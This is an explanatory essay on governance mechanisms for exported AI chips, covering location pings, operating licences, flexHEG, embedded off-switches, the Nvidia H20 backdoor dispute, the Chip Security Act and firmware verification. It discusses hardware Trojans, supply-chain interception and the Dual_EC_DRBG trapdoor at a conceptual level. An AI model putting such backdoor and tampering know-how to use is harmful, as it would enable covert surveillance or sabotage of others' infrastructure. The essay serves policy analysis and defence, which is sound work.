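# Open and Verifiable Hardware Designs as a Way to Make Exported Chip Governance Acceptable

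## Why importing states distrust governed chips

Open hardware has a design that anyone may read, and often copy and change. Hardware is verifiable if an outsider can check the finished product against its design. Both ideas now figure in a dispute about export control. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, to China and some other countries. Smugglers have evaded the restrictions, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they brought more than 450,000 such chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Lawmakers and researchers have responded by proposing chip governance mechanisms, which are functions in or around a chip that let an outside party check or limit where or how someone uses it.

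The exporting state is the state whose law governs the sale, in practice mostly the United States, and the importing state is where the buyer uses the chip. To the buyer, a function that reports to a foreign government looks much like spying equipment, whatever its stated purpose, and a function that can stop the chip looks like a threat to the buyer's data centres. The stated purpose might also be cover for a backdoor, meaning any undisclosed way, in hardware or software, to read from, control or disable a system. Supporters of openness hope that published designs and code, together with independent inspection, would answer these fears. Whether these measures can do so depends first on how a chip is designed and made, because someone could interfere at every stage.

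### From design files to data centre

Engineers design an AI chip by writing code in a hardware description language, which specifies how each part of the chip behaves at each tick of its clock. Most companies license some ready-made blocks, such as the circuits that connect a processor to its memory, from specialist firms. Software tools then turn the code into a network of logic gates, and the network into a layout, the geometric pattern that the factory will print. Most designers do not own a factory. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, sends its layouts mainly to TSMC in Taiwan, which uses them to make masks and then uses the masks to build the circuit on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. Other plants test the chips and package them with memory. Before a chip ships, the maker also gives it a secret key that can later be used to verify the chip's identity.

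A finished chip does little without firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages it. When the chip powers on, a small circuit and a little code, together called the root of trust, run first and check the vendor's digital signature on whatever loads next. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, told Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user, and that each transaction is an opportunity for smuggling. Each transaction is also an opportunity for tampering. Once the server is in a data centre, the operator connects it to a network and keeps installing firmware updates for as long as it stays in service.

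An implant, or hardware Trojan, is a malicious change to the physical hardware. A dishonest engineer or the supplier of a licensed design block could write one into the design files, where a careful reader might find it. A corrupted design tool or a factory could add one later, leaving no trace in the design files. Someone with access to the shipment could add a part to the circuit board or swap a component. A firmware backdoor doesn't require access to the factory. Anyone who holds the vendor's signing key, legitimately or by theft, can send out a new version years after the sale, and the chip will accept it as genuine. Even an honest vendor poses some risk, because its government may be able to order it to add a backdoor.

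Tampering in transit has a documented precedent. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked internal NSA documents to journalists. One of them, a 2010 report that the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, described how NSA staff routinely intercepted routers, servers and other network equipment on the way from the United States to foreign customers, installed surveillance tools, restored the factory packaging and sent the goods on. The documents concern network equipment, and they do not show that the manufacturers took part. But they gave importing states a reason for suspicion that even a trustworthy vendor could not remove, because the tampering happened after the equipment had left the vendor's control.

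### What the mechanisms would do

Location verification checks that a chip is roughly where its owner says it is. Feldgoise and his colleagues at CSET compared five kinds: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and ping-based location verification, a form of geolocation, met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspectors never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did, but he added that pings have serious limitations too.

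The ping method uses a signal's travel time to limit how far away a chip can be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times its reply, which contains cryptographic proof of the chip's identity. If the round trip takes time t and the signal travels at speed v, the chip is at most vt/2 away. A reply within 5 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 750 kilometres even at the speed of light in a vacuum, and within about 500 kilometres through optical fibre, where light is slower. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, could not answer a Malaysian server that fast. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion also delays signals.

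This exchange doesn't require the chip to disclose what its owner is computing, but the owner has to run code that responds to an outside server and trust that the code sends nothing else.

Usage reporting collects more information than a location check. The chip or its firmware records details of the work, such as how many chips ran together and for how long, and sends a summary to an outside party. An exporting state has reason to want this because a chip's location does not show who is using it. Some Chinese firms rent computing power in overseas data centres instead of buying chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, and a chip rented in Malaysia would pass every location check. Usage reporting raises the most serious secrecy concerns of these mechanisms for the importing state, since even a summary of workloads could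 reveal commercial or military information.

An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission that a chip needs to do some or all of its work. The chip uses a stored public key to check the signature, checks the expiry date, and stops or slows down once that date passes. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has pressed for such controls in Congress, told Reuters before the first bill appeared that he wanted rules to stop chips from booting without a proper export licence. Some designs would open the rule-checking processor to public scrutiny, including flexHEG, a proposed open-source processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. The importer's fear of remote shutdown would still be accurate, because the published design would let the issuer shut the chip down by declining to renew its licence.

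Exporting states' stated aims are narrower than what the mechanisms could do. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, spoke of confidence that exported chips do not reach the Chinese military, as quoted in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to end it. Importers could also benefit. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) raises the possibility of looser export rules and larger, faster shipments for partner countries whose chips carry the mechanisms.

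### The H20 dispute

China was the first importing state to turn this distrust into an official demand. Nvidia had developed the H20, a less capable AI chip, for the Chinese market after the United States tightened its export rules in late 2023. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet and data regulator, summoned Nvidia. The notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), required the company to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to hand over supporting material. The regulator said it did so because US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature.

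Neither ground is a finding about the H20. The lawmakers were proposing a future requirement. The regulator did not name a flaw, report a test or identify the experts. Reuters had earlier reported Foster's view that tracking technology was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts had agreed with him. The regulator may have had statements like these in mind, but it did not cite them, and they concerned only tracking. Foster also proposed rules for stopping unlicensed chips, but that proposal was not evidence that the H20 contained a hidden off switch.

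The summons was also a mild legal step. Geopolitechs notes that Chinese law does not ordinarily treat a summons as a penalty, and that the regulator had not opened a formal cybersecurity review. The threat of a review was still serious. After the US memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products from their supply chains, and other Chinese firms grew wary of dealing with it.

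Nvidia denied the charge at once. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who said that the company's chips have no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. In a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia rejects kill switches as a matter of policy, arguing that they would give hackers a single point of attack, and compares them with the Clipper Chip.

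Clipper was an NSA-designed encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993. It offered strong encryption, but the government kept the means to rebuild each chip's key in escrow so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. Nvidia recalls that researchers found fundamental flaws in Clipper and that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence. The loss of confidence matters more here, because the escrow was public knowledge and knowing about it did not make people want the chip. The best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while defeating the escrow, so it harmed the government's access more than users' secrecy. The encryption algorithm also remained classified until 1998, which makes Clipper weak evidence about how buyers would receive a mechanism whose whole design they could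 read.

Nvidia's denial that its chips have hardware backdoors did not satisfy the Chinese press. In August 2025 People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, wrote that Nvidia must produce "convincing security proofs" to regain the trust of Chinese users, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, went further and alleged that Nvidia chips could be shut down remotely through a hardware backdoor.

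It is hard to know how much of this was about security. Yuyuan Tantian also complained that the H20 was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, and reminded readers that they could choose not to buy it. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned of backdoors in foreign chips and suggested that people in sensitive posts could use domestic ones. A government that wants its own chip industry to grow has a reason to sustain such doubts, and publishing code would not remove that reason. Still, the People's Daily demand for "convincing" proof seems fair. It is harder to meet than it looks, because proving that a chip lacks a hidden function is different from proving that it has a visible one.

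Sales to China have since dwindled, though the security dispute does not fully explain the decline. Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg in early December 2026 that Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China and had stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip that Washington licenses for Chinese customers. The company still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. Its revenue from Chinese data centres was already near zero in August, according to The Standard. Eastland does not say why the H200 sales stopped, so it is unclear from these figures whether the backdoor accusation, Chinese industrial policy or American restrictions reduced sales the most.

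### The Chip Security Act

The tracking proposal that alarmed Beijing was the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a matching bill in the House, with Foster among his co-sponsors. The sponsors have since made it less intrusive. The original gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. A marked-up draft from the House Rules Committee in July 2025 extended this to a year, added on-site audits to the permitted methods and introduced a clause about kill switches. It also listed "workload verification methods" and ways to modify the functions of illicitly acquired chips as matters for later study. Neither appears in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Huizenga offered to the House defence bill in June 2026.

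The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to none, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. That text allowed software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) gives on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as examples. An exporter might therefore satisfy the law without adding any code to the chip. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits would let an owner move incriminating equipment before the auditors came, and wants inspections at random or at very short notice. Such inspections are sensible enforcement, but an importing state might well find them harder to accept than a location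 ping.

Several provisions of the June 2026 text bear directly on the importer's fears:

- Commerce may keep a record of the location and current end-user of every covered chip abroad. For an importing state, that amounts to a foreign register of its AI infrastructure.
- Commerce may vary the mechanisms by region and by party, and must consider how its rules can work in countries with data-protection or data-localisation laws.
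- Commerce must study stronger mechanisms within two years and may later require them on new exports. In doing so it must give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks.
- Nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a function that disables a chip outside an approved area), or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware.
- The requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States.

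The kill-switch clause limits only what Congress orders. It does not stop Commerce from requiring a kill switch under its other powers, which the text leaves intact. The security wording has also weakened. The 2025 draft disclaimed any direction to "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, while the 2026 text disclaims only a direction to "meaningfully undermine" it. Huizenga's list of those Commerce must consult includes supply-chain companies, security experts and academics, but names no foreign government.

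By July 2026 the Senate's managers planned to put the Act into their version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to a report that the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) republished. The Act was in that version by November, though the administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved attaching it to the final package. He was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed. Eastland's sources told her that the bills had changed little, and she describes the measure as a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring. At the time of her report Congress had not yet released or passed the package. The Act was still a bill as of 4 December 2026, but its prospects were good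 because Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for half a century.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could comply. They put nothing in writing, and the company has not confirmed his account. On 30 November, before the vote, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its own chip-monitoring software, to confirm the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. The tool already covered more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.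 The Chinese regulator's claim about tracking has therefore held up better than its claim about shutdown, since Nvidia can locate chips with software it has publicly announced. This does not show that the H20 had a secret way to do so.

These arrangements will mainly affect countries other than China. Washington most wants to trace the chips it allows into Malaysia, Singapore and other third countries, from which smugglers can send them on. The governments there have less reason than Beijing to reject American hardware outright, so evidence about what the hardware does is more useful to them.

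### Four questions for an importer

Nvidia gave a general answer to Beijing's general question about backdoors. An importing state that wants to base its decision on evidence has to ask four separate questions: what the mechanism does, whether the published code is the code that runs, whether the silicon matches the design, and who can change the rules.

A competent reader of a complete published design could tell what a mechanism does, such as whether a location check sends only a timed reply or includes usage logs in the same message. Little design detail exists so far for the American bill, because Commerce would choose the mechanisms only after the bill became law.

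Even if the vendor publishes everything, the buyer still receives a compiled and signed binary, and cannot tell from the published source code what that binary contains or which version a given chip has loaded. The buyer therefore needs evidence that the binary was built from that source. The buyer also needs attestation, a signed statement from the device identifying itself and the code it has loaded.

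Even if a chip's code is trustworthy, its hardware may not be. An extra circuit that appears in no design file could copy out keys or falsify the attestation. To check for one, someone has to compare the physical chip with its layout, for instance by imaging it. This is hard for a chip like the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022, which has 80 billion transistors.

Control over the rules depends on keys, contracts and law, so it stays open even if the first three answers are perfect. The holder of the signing key can replace the firmware, and the issuer of an operating licence can attach new conditions at the next renewal. Legislatures and companies can also change their positions. Foster told MIT Technology Review, in an interview relayed by Infobae, that next year he will propose a stricter law requiring advanced chips to verify a licence in order to operate. Nvidia defended optional,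 user-controlled software in its blog post as the acceptable alternative to hardware controls, but it has now made one such program compulsory for some of its foreign customers. A buyer could not have discovered that decision by inspecting the chips beforehand.

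## Published designs for governance mechanisms

The Commerce Department has not chosen a mechanism, so an importer must start from researchers' proposals to learn what one would do and who could change it. The most detailed proposal is flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). It grew out of an idea from the researcher David Dalrymple, and ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, commissioned a three-part study of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole system. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers its use between states.

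The proposal has a wider purpose than export control. It is meant for rival states that want to check one another's AI development without revealing secrets, but cannot find an inspector they all trust. A device would replace the inspector, and its design would be fully open so that every side could examine it. The material published so far describes an architecture, with some pseudocode and cost estimates, but does not include the complete set of design files that a careful importer would want.

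### How flexHEG would work

In one proposed design, an AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor sit together in a sealed enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose processor between the AI chip and everything outside. In the version that Petrie and Aarne propose for more robust guarantees, it controls the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. They call a component in this position an interlock. It can record or block whatever passes through it, and it can treat the AI chip as a black box, so the chip's maker could keep most of the chip's design secret.

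The guarantee processor is also the most sensitive part of the design for an importer. It can read the model weights, training data and customers' queries that pass through it, so keeping them secret depends on what the processor sends out.

The guarantee processor would encrypt data leaving the enclosure so that only the intended recipient could read it, and it would sign statements with a private key stored inside. Suppose three devices contribute 40, 35 and 20 units of computation to one model. Each attaches a signed receipt to its results. Another guarantee processor then adds up the receipts and signs a statement that the model used less than 100 units. Anyone who checks the signature learns that the model stayed under the limit, but not the exact total or anything about the data.

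Small design choices change how much an outsider learns about a data centre. Before two devices can exchange encrypted data, each needs the other's public key, and Petrie and Aarne describe two ways to get it. In one, the device requests the key and permission to connect from an outside governance system, which reveals to that system how the owner has wired the data centre together. In the other, the device looks up the key in a stored table, and the owner discloses nothing. An importer could see from a published design which version it was buying.

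The enclosure protects all this from tampering by the owner or anyone else. Its sensors might include a conductive mesh whose resistance changes when someone cuts it. If they detect a breach, a response circuit erases the secrets inside, including the signing key, so an owner who breaks in can no longer produce believable statements. The circuit could also destroy the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest capacitors that would discharge a damaging voltage into the chip, one-time switches called antifuses that would make it inoperable, or a layer of nanothermite that would burn it.

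A self-destruct device in the design will worry a buyer who already fears remote shutdown. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping tamper detection and response fully self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely. A reader can check this in a finished design by confirming that no signal runs from the guarantee processor or the network to the response circuit, but checking the delivered hardware requires physical inspection.

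The design also depends on regular updates. In the example given, the guarantee processor must install new firmware every three months, or it blocks the AI chip. The updates would fix security flaws and add new rules, and could also lengthen or shorten the interval. Whoever signs the firmware can therefore stop chips by not issuing an update. Petrie and colleagues make the same point about operating licences. An owner controls which messages reach a device and could filter out a command to stop, so the only reliable way to turn it off remotely is to let a permission expire. The update rule is thus an openly stated way to disable a chip from abroad, even though separating the tamper circuit removes another.

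Little of this exists as hardware. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned only one prototype, which measures a chip's power use at high resolution and is far short of an interlock. At that time, only four cryptographic devices on sale held the highest rating for physical protection under FIPS 140, the US government's standard. An enclosure for AI chips would have to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably break into even the best current enclosures. They estimate that building a working version independently would cost $10 million to $100 million, including 10 to 40 person-years to design an open-source guarantee processor.

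flexHEG's proponents hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but estimated that even an easy integration with existing hardware would take two to four years. They estimated that building flexHEG into new AI chips, and having those chips replace older ones in frontier development, would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer started. An importing state negotiating in 2026 is therefore discussing a proposal that it could still influence.

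### Who can change the rules

Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for the update check. The device stores the public keys of n authorised signers and a threshold k. When new firmware arrives, the device computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the firmware. It accepts the firmware only if at least k different authorised signers have validly signed the hash. An update may change the list of signers or k, so an importer has to ask about the next list as well as the current one.

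If the owner holds the only key, the owner decides what to prove with the device and to whom, and an exporting state gets evidence only by making it a condition of sale. Petrie and colleagues also describe binding commitments, in which an owner locks a device into a rule for a fixed period, cannot undo the lock early, and can show others that it is in place.

If the exporting state holds the only key, n and k are both 1. That state writes the rules, decides when the firmware expires, and can add usage reporting to the next update without anyone else's approval. The owner can read the new code if the state publishes it, but must install it or lose the use of the chip.

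With a quorum, several states hold keys. In the basic arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, a small group of major states or blocs must all sign any change, so k equals n and each member has a veto. This makes new rules hard to pass, which protects members against rules that serve one state's politics but also lets the member least concerned about risk limit how strict the rules can be.

Majority voting is faster but offers less protection. If a rule needs k of n votes, a state can block it alone only by holding more than n − k votes. If five states have one vote each and a rule needs four, no state can stop the other four from slowing down the type of chip it relies on. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. Smaller states might share a veto as a bloc. A country like Malaysia would then have a say in how the bloc used its key, though probably no veto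 of its own.

### Protections for the importer

Aarne and Petrie would give every update an expiry date, which the device would enforce with an internal clock. This would protect importers from unequal treatment, since a rival state could otherwise keep its chips on older, looser rules while everyone else obeyed the new ones. But if the approvers disagreed and signed no new updates, every device would lock. An approver that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips could refuse to sign in order to disable everyone else's.

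The proposed remedy is to require fewer approvers to extend the life of the current firmware than to change the rules, but the right number is hard to choose. If one signature is enough, an approver can sign a stricter update with the others and then quietly extend the old version for its own data centres. If two out of three are needed, any two approvers can refuse to extend the firmware and make demands of the third. Attestation would expose most cheating, because each chip would report which firmware version it had loaded, but a state could still claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit.

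A fallback ruleset would make the lock-down less severe. When its firmware expired, the device would keep working under a permanent, more restrictive set of rules, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. These rules could let the owner of a small cluster of chips run anything on it, provided the devices could confirm that the cluster had too little outside bandwidth to form part of a larger one.

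It could also include irrevocably allowed workloads. An authority signs a particular job, such as running a certain model with its safeguards in place, and no one can later withdraw the permission. A country whose data centres mostly served approved models could keep those services running during a dispute with the signers, but it could not train large models of its own.

A fallback ruleset is the protection an importer should want most, but the first devices are the least likely to have it. Its purpose is to give owners rules that nobody can force them to update, so any loophole would remain on every device whose owner declined the fix. The dangers of an approved model may also emerge only years after an authority has signed it. Aarne and Petrie consider a fallback very challenging for early versions and suggest adding it later.

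In Dalrymple's original plan, the rules would also have limited future rules, so that no update could ever make a device report to an authority. Petrie and colleagues conclude that early versions probably cannot do this, because someone would have to define "phoning home" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a program to recognise them, and then write firmware that nobody could ever correct. They add that the rule-makers might not agree to restrict themselves in this way.

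A much simpler safeguard is to make updates voluntary. Owners would then install only updates that improved their position, so the rules could loosen over time but never tighten. That suits an importer well but is less useful to an exporter who wants to close a loophole.

### Two simpler designs

Location verification, in which a landmark server times a chip's reply, requires far less of the hardware. Petrie and colleagues point out that the chip can instead send the signal, time the landmark's reply, and sign a statement that it is inside a permitted area. The chip need not identify itself to the landmark, and its owner need not disclose even a rough position.

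An owner who answers a landmark's ping can still make the result less precise by delaying the reply. The test sets only a maximum distance, so a delay can make a chip look farther away but not nearer. The chip could then prove that it was in the right region while disclosing little more. But a landmark close to the data centre could measure the chip's position quite precisely, so an importer should check the landmarks' locations as well as the code.

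The method fails if a smuggler extracts the chip's identity key, because another device can then use the key to respond from the permitted country while the chip works elsewhere. A flexHEG enclosure would make the key harder to extract.

Location verification can also become a means of control. If a chip must get a reply from a landmark before it will work, whoever runs the landmarks can disable the chip by not replying. Petrie and colleagues suggest anonymous signals, so that the operator cannot single out one chip, and landmarks run by several states, so that no single state can cut off a country. They concede that an operator might undermine the anonymity by ignoring any chip that did not identify itself.

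The second design is a pure off switch. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, through an AI chip. Each controls something the chip cannot do without, such as part of its addition logic or a junction that routes data. A block works in the following steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
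2. The block generates a nonce, a number that it uses only once, and sends it out to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own circuitry and raises its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the block stops the logic it controls.

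A thief would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The blocks take up little chip area. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. The importer depends heavily on the authoriser, because the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, and even a restart after a power cut needs fresh permission.

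Petrie acknowledges that the nonces may also cause concern about data leakage, especially in data centres that their owners keep off the internet. Petrie puts the output at roughly 10 kilobytes, which is tiny next to a model's weights but enough to hold about 300 encryption keys of 256 bits each. Properly encrypted data looks like random numbers, so an owner who inspected the outgoing traffic could not tell genuine nonces from encrypted stolen keys.

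He also sketches a version in which each nonce combines the block's identity number with a count of the licences the block has used. He suggests this because random number generators are hard to verify, but it would also ease the leakage problem, since an owner could predict every nonce and reject any other value. The flexHEG licence avoids outgoing data altogether by relying on a clock or cycle counter inside the device. Petrie and Aarne note that the licence could arrive through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction.

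Petrie's paper does not settle who should authorise use, but mentions domestic regulators and the parties to an international agreement as options. Under his design, the choice would be hard to change later because the factory builds the public key into the circuit. A state that joined an agreement after buying its chips could gain a share of control over them only if the existing key holder agreed.

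Full publication would let a reader settle some questions about each design and leave others open:

| Design | What a reader can check | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | What the guarantee processor may send out, whether any signal reaches the tamper circuit, and how many signatures an update needs | What later updates will contain and how long the enclosure would withstand a state's laboratory |
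| Signal-timing location verification | What the chip's message contains, which side does the timing, and whether the chip identifies itself | What the landmark operators record and whether anyone has copied the chip's identity key |
| Embedded off-switches | What stops without a licence, how long an allowance lasts, and which public key the layout contains | Who will hold the private key, when they would refuse a licence, and whether the nonces are really random |

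For all three designs, a reader also cannot tell from the documents whether the delivered chip matches them.

### Agreeing on an open design

States that want to adopt an open design together could review an existing one or create a new one jointly. In a review, the side that owns the design hands over its documents and source code, and experts from the other side go through each decision with the designers and investigate any choice the designers cannot justify. Reviewing is quicker because much of the technology is already on the market.

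Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial products are a good starting point, because companies rush new chips to market, seldom design them to withstand a hostile state, and often tie the security parts to other proprietary systems. They think open-source projects are a better base, and name two root-of-trust designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, and an operating-system kernel, seL4.

Reviewers have trouble detecting weaknesses that look like ordinary design choices. Aarne and Petrie illustrate this with two American cryptographic standards that people have suspected the NSA of weakening on purpose, though the two cases ended differently.

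IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the 1970s with NSA involvement, and the US government adopted it in 1977. The algorithm was public, but its designers did not fully explain how they had chosen the numbers in its substitution tables, and critics wondered whether the tables concealed a trapdoor. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new attack, differential cryptanalysis, and DES proved unusually resistant to it. Don Coppersmith of IBM later confirmed that the designers had known about the attack, had chosen the tables to withstand it, and had kept their reasons secret after discussions with the NSA. The suspicion was therefore wrong, but it had lasted well over a decade. The real weakness of DES was its short key length, which had been public from the start.

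Dual_EC_DRBG, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2006, is a method for generating the random numbers from which encryption keys are made. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, and the standard did not show how they were chosen. In simplified form, the generator has a secret state s, outputs sQ, and derives its next state from sP. If whoever picked the points knows a number d for which P = dQ, they can multiply the output by d to get dsQ, which equals sP. They can then work out the next state and predict all later output.

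Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007. A mathematician could tell from the published text that such a d had to exist, but not whether anybody knew it. Snowden's documents strengthened the suspicion that somebody did in 2013, and NIST then withdrew the method.

DES and Dual_EC_DRBG were both public standards, but people doubted why their designers had chosen certain values. An explanation would have cleared the DES tables of suspicion much sooner. For Dual_EC_DRBG, a later explanation might not have been enough. It would have been safer to generate its points by a public procedure that prevented anyone from knowing d, the secret number that relates them.

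In a joint design process, engineers from states that distrust one another would compare the alternatives at every step, require a reason for each choice, and settle on options that no major participant objected to. Aarne and Petrie think a detailed review could probably deal with most doubts about software and the guarantee processor's logic, because mathematical methods can help check a finished design. They see a stronger case for designing the enclosure from scratch, because physical protection is a less established science and mathematical methods help less there.

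A weakness of joint design is that any participant could sabotage it. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a state that steers the enclosure towards a design it knows how to defeat with a particular kind of laser. The other participants would have to notice the flaw, and the states with the best laboratories would have a large advantage. Rival blocs that could not work together might build duplicate processors that check each other, but they would still need an enclosure they all trusted.

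### Hidden and acknowledged power

In the H20 dispute, the Chinese regulator asked Nvidia about hidden functions. A complete published design, with proof that the delivered product matched it, would answer that question well. It would do little to reassure an importer who objects to the power the exporter openly claims. An importer who reads the flexHEG design learns for certain that the chip can stop working after three months unless the required people sign. If those people all work for a foreign government, the importer has more reason to worry after reading the design.

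Most of FlexHEG's safeguards against abuse depend on shared control. A veto, a quorum and a majority's power to extend the firmware all require several states to hold keys. If one exporting state were the only signer, only the fallback ruleset and voluntary updates could still protect the owner. Aarne and Petrie consider letting one bloc build the enclosures for a rival's chips, but think the same approach would probably not work for the guarantee processor, because the builder might use deliberate flaws in its licence mechanism to restrict the rival's chips in unexpected ways. An importer that bought American chips with an American guarantee processor would be in the rival's position.

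The proposed treaties would be mutual, with each state accepting checks on its own chips in return for checks on the others'. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, exempts chips inside the United States.

An exporting state can already pressure its customers by refusing to sell to them. Petrie and colleagues argue that a device which only verifies adds no coercive power, since the owner knows what it is reporting and can refuse to report it. This is persuasive up to a point. An owner who refuses a location check may lose the next shipment, whereas an owner who is denied an operating licence loses a data centre that is already running. Publishing a mechanism's design is most useful to an importer here, because it can show that the mechanism only verifies.

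However, it can show this only for the firmware on the chip today. If the exporter alone signs updates and the device must install them, a later version could turn a reporting tool into a licensing tool. To prevent this, the importer would need either the right to decline updates or a signing key required for every update. An exporter worried about smuggling would find it hard to grant such a key, because the importing state could then block the fix for a loophole that smugglers were using. The exporter could more easily accept voluntary updates for a simple location check, because it can still see which version each chip is running and refuse further sales to owners who fall behind. Voluntary updates would not work for Foster's proposed licence requirement, which is meant to bind owners who do not consent.

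Petrie and colleagues suggest that the United States first require early versions of the technology in data centres abroad, as part of its export controls. Shared international control would come later, once major governments were convinced that AI was dangerous enough to need it. They admit that the early system would not be entirely trustworthy, partly because no outsiders would have scrutinised how the chips were made. An importing state would thus have to accept the exporter's control first, expecting the exporter to share it later, and a published design cannot commit the exporter to doing so.

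## Open firmware and proof of what is running

An importing state that has read a mechanism's source code still needs evidence that its chips are running that code. Engineers have good techniques for showing that a binary (the machine instructions a compiler makes from source code) came from a given source and that nobody altered it on the way to the chip. These techniques are less useful against a dishonest vendor, because several of them rely on a key or a circuit that the vendor supplied.

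### Checking one release

Suppose Malaysia buys AI chips whose location-check firmware is entirely open. The vendor releases version 7, and a government laboratory in Kuala Lumpur wants to know whether the chips in a local data centre are running it.

The laboratory's reviewers first read the source code and find that the location check sends only a timed reply. This shows what the source code does, provided the reviewers understood it and missed no flaw disguised as an ordinary mistake.

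Next, the laboratory compiles the source itself. Compiling the same source twice often produces different files, because build tools insert the date or local folder names, or process files in whatever order the disk lists them. To make the build reproducible, the vendor publishes the exact versions of the compiler and libraries and fixes details such as dates and file order, so that anyone who repeats the build gets an identical file.

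The laboratory then computes a 384-bit hash of its own file and of the vendor's, leaving out the vendor's signature, which only the vendor can make. If the hashes match, the files are the same for all practical purposes, since finding a different file with the same hash would take about 2³⁸⁴ attempts. A match therefore shows that the published source produces the vendor's binary. The laboratory is still assuming that the compiler added nothing of its own, and it has learned nothing yet about the accelerators.

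A valid signature on the binary shows that someone with the vendor's private key approved version 7. But that person could also have signed a second binary with a hidden function, labelled it version 7, and sent it only to Malaysia.

Secure boot makes the accelerator check firmware signatures whenever it starts. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the sequence on Hopper and Blackwell, two recent generations of Nvidia accelerator. A small security processor starts from read-only memory inside the chip, then checks and starts a first piece of firmware, which checks and starts the main firmware. This keeps out unsigned code, assuming that the read-only code works as described. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) point out in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that secure boot cannot show that signed firmware is free of vulnerabilities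 or that the vendor has not since revoked it. It also would not stop the second binary, because that binary's signature is genuine.

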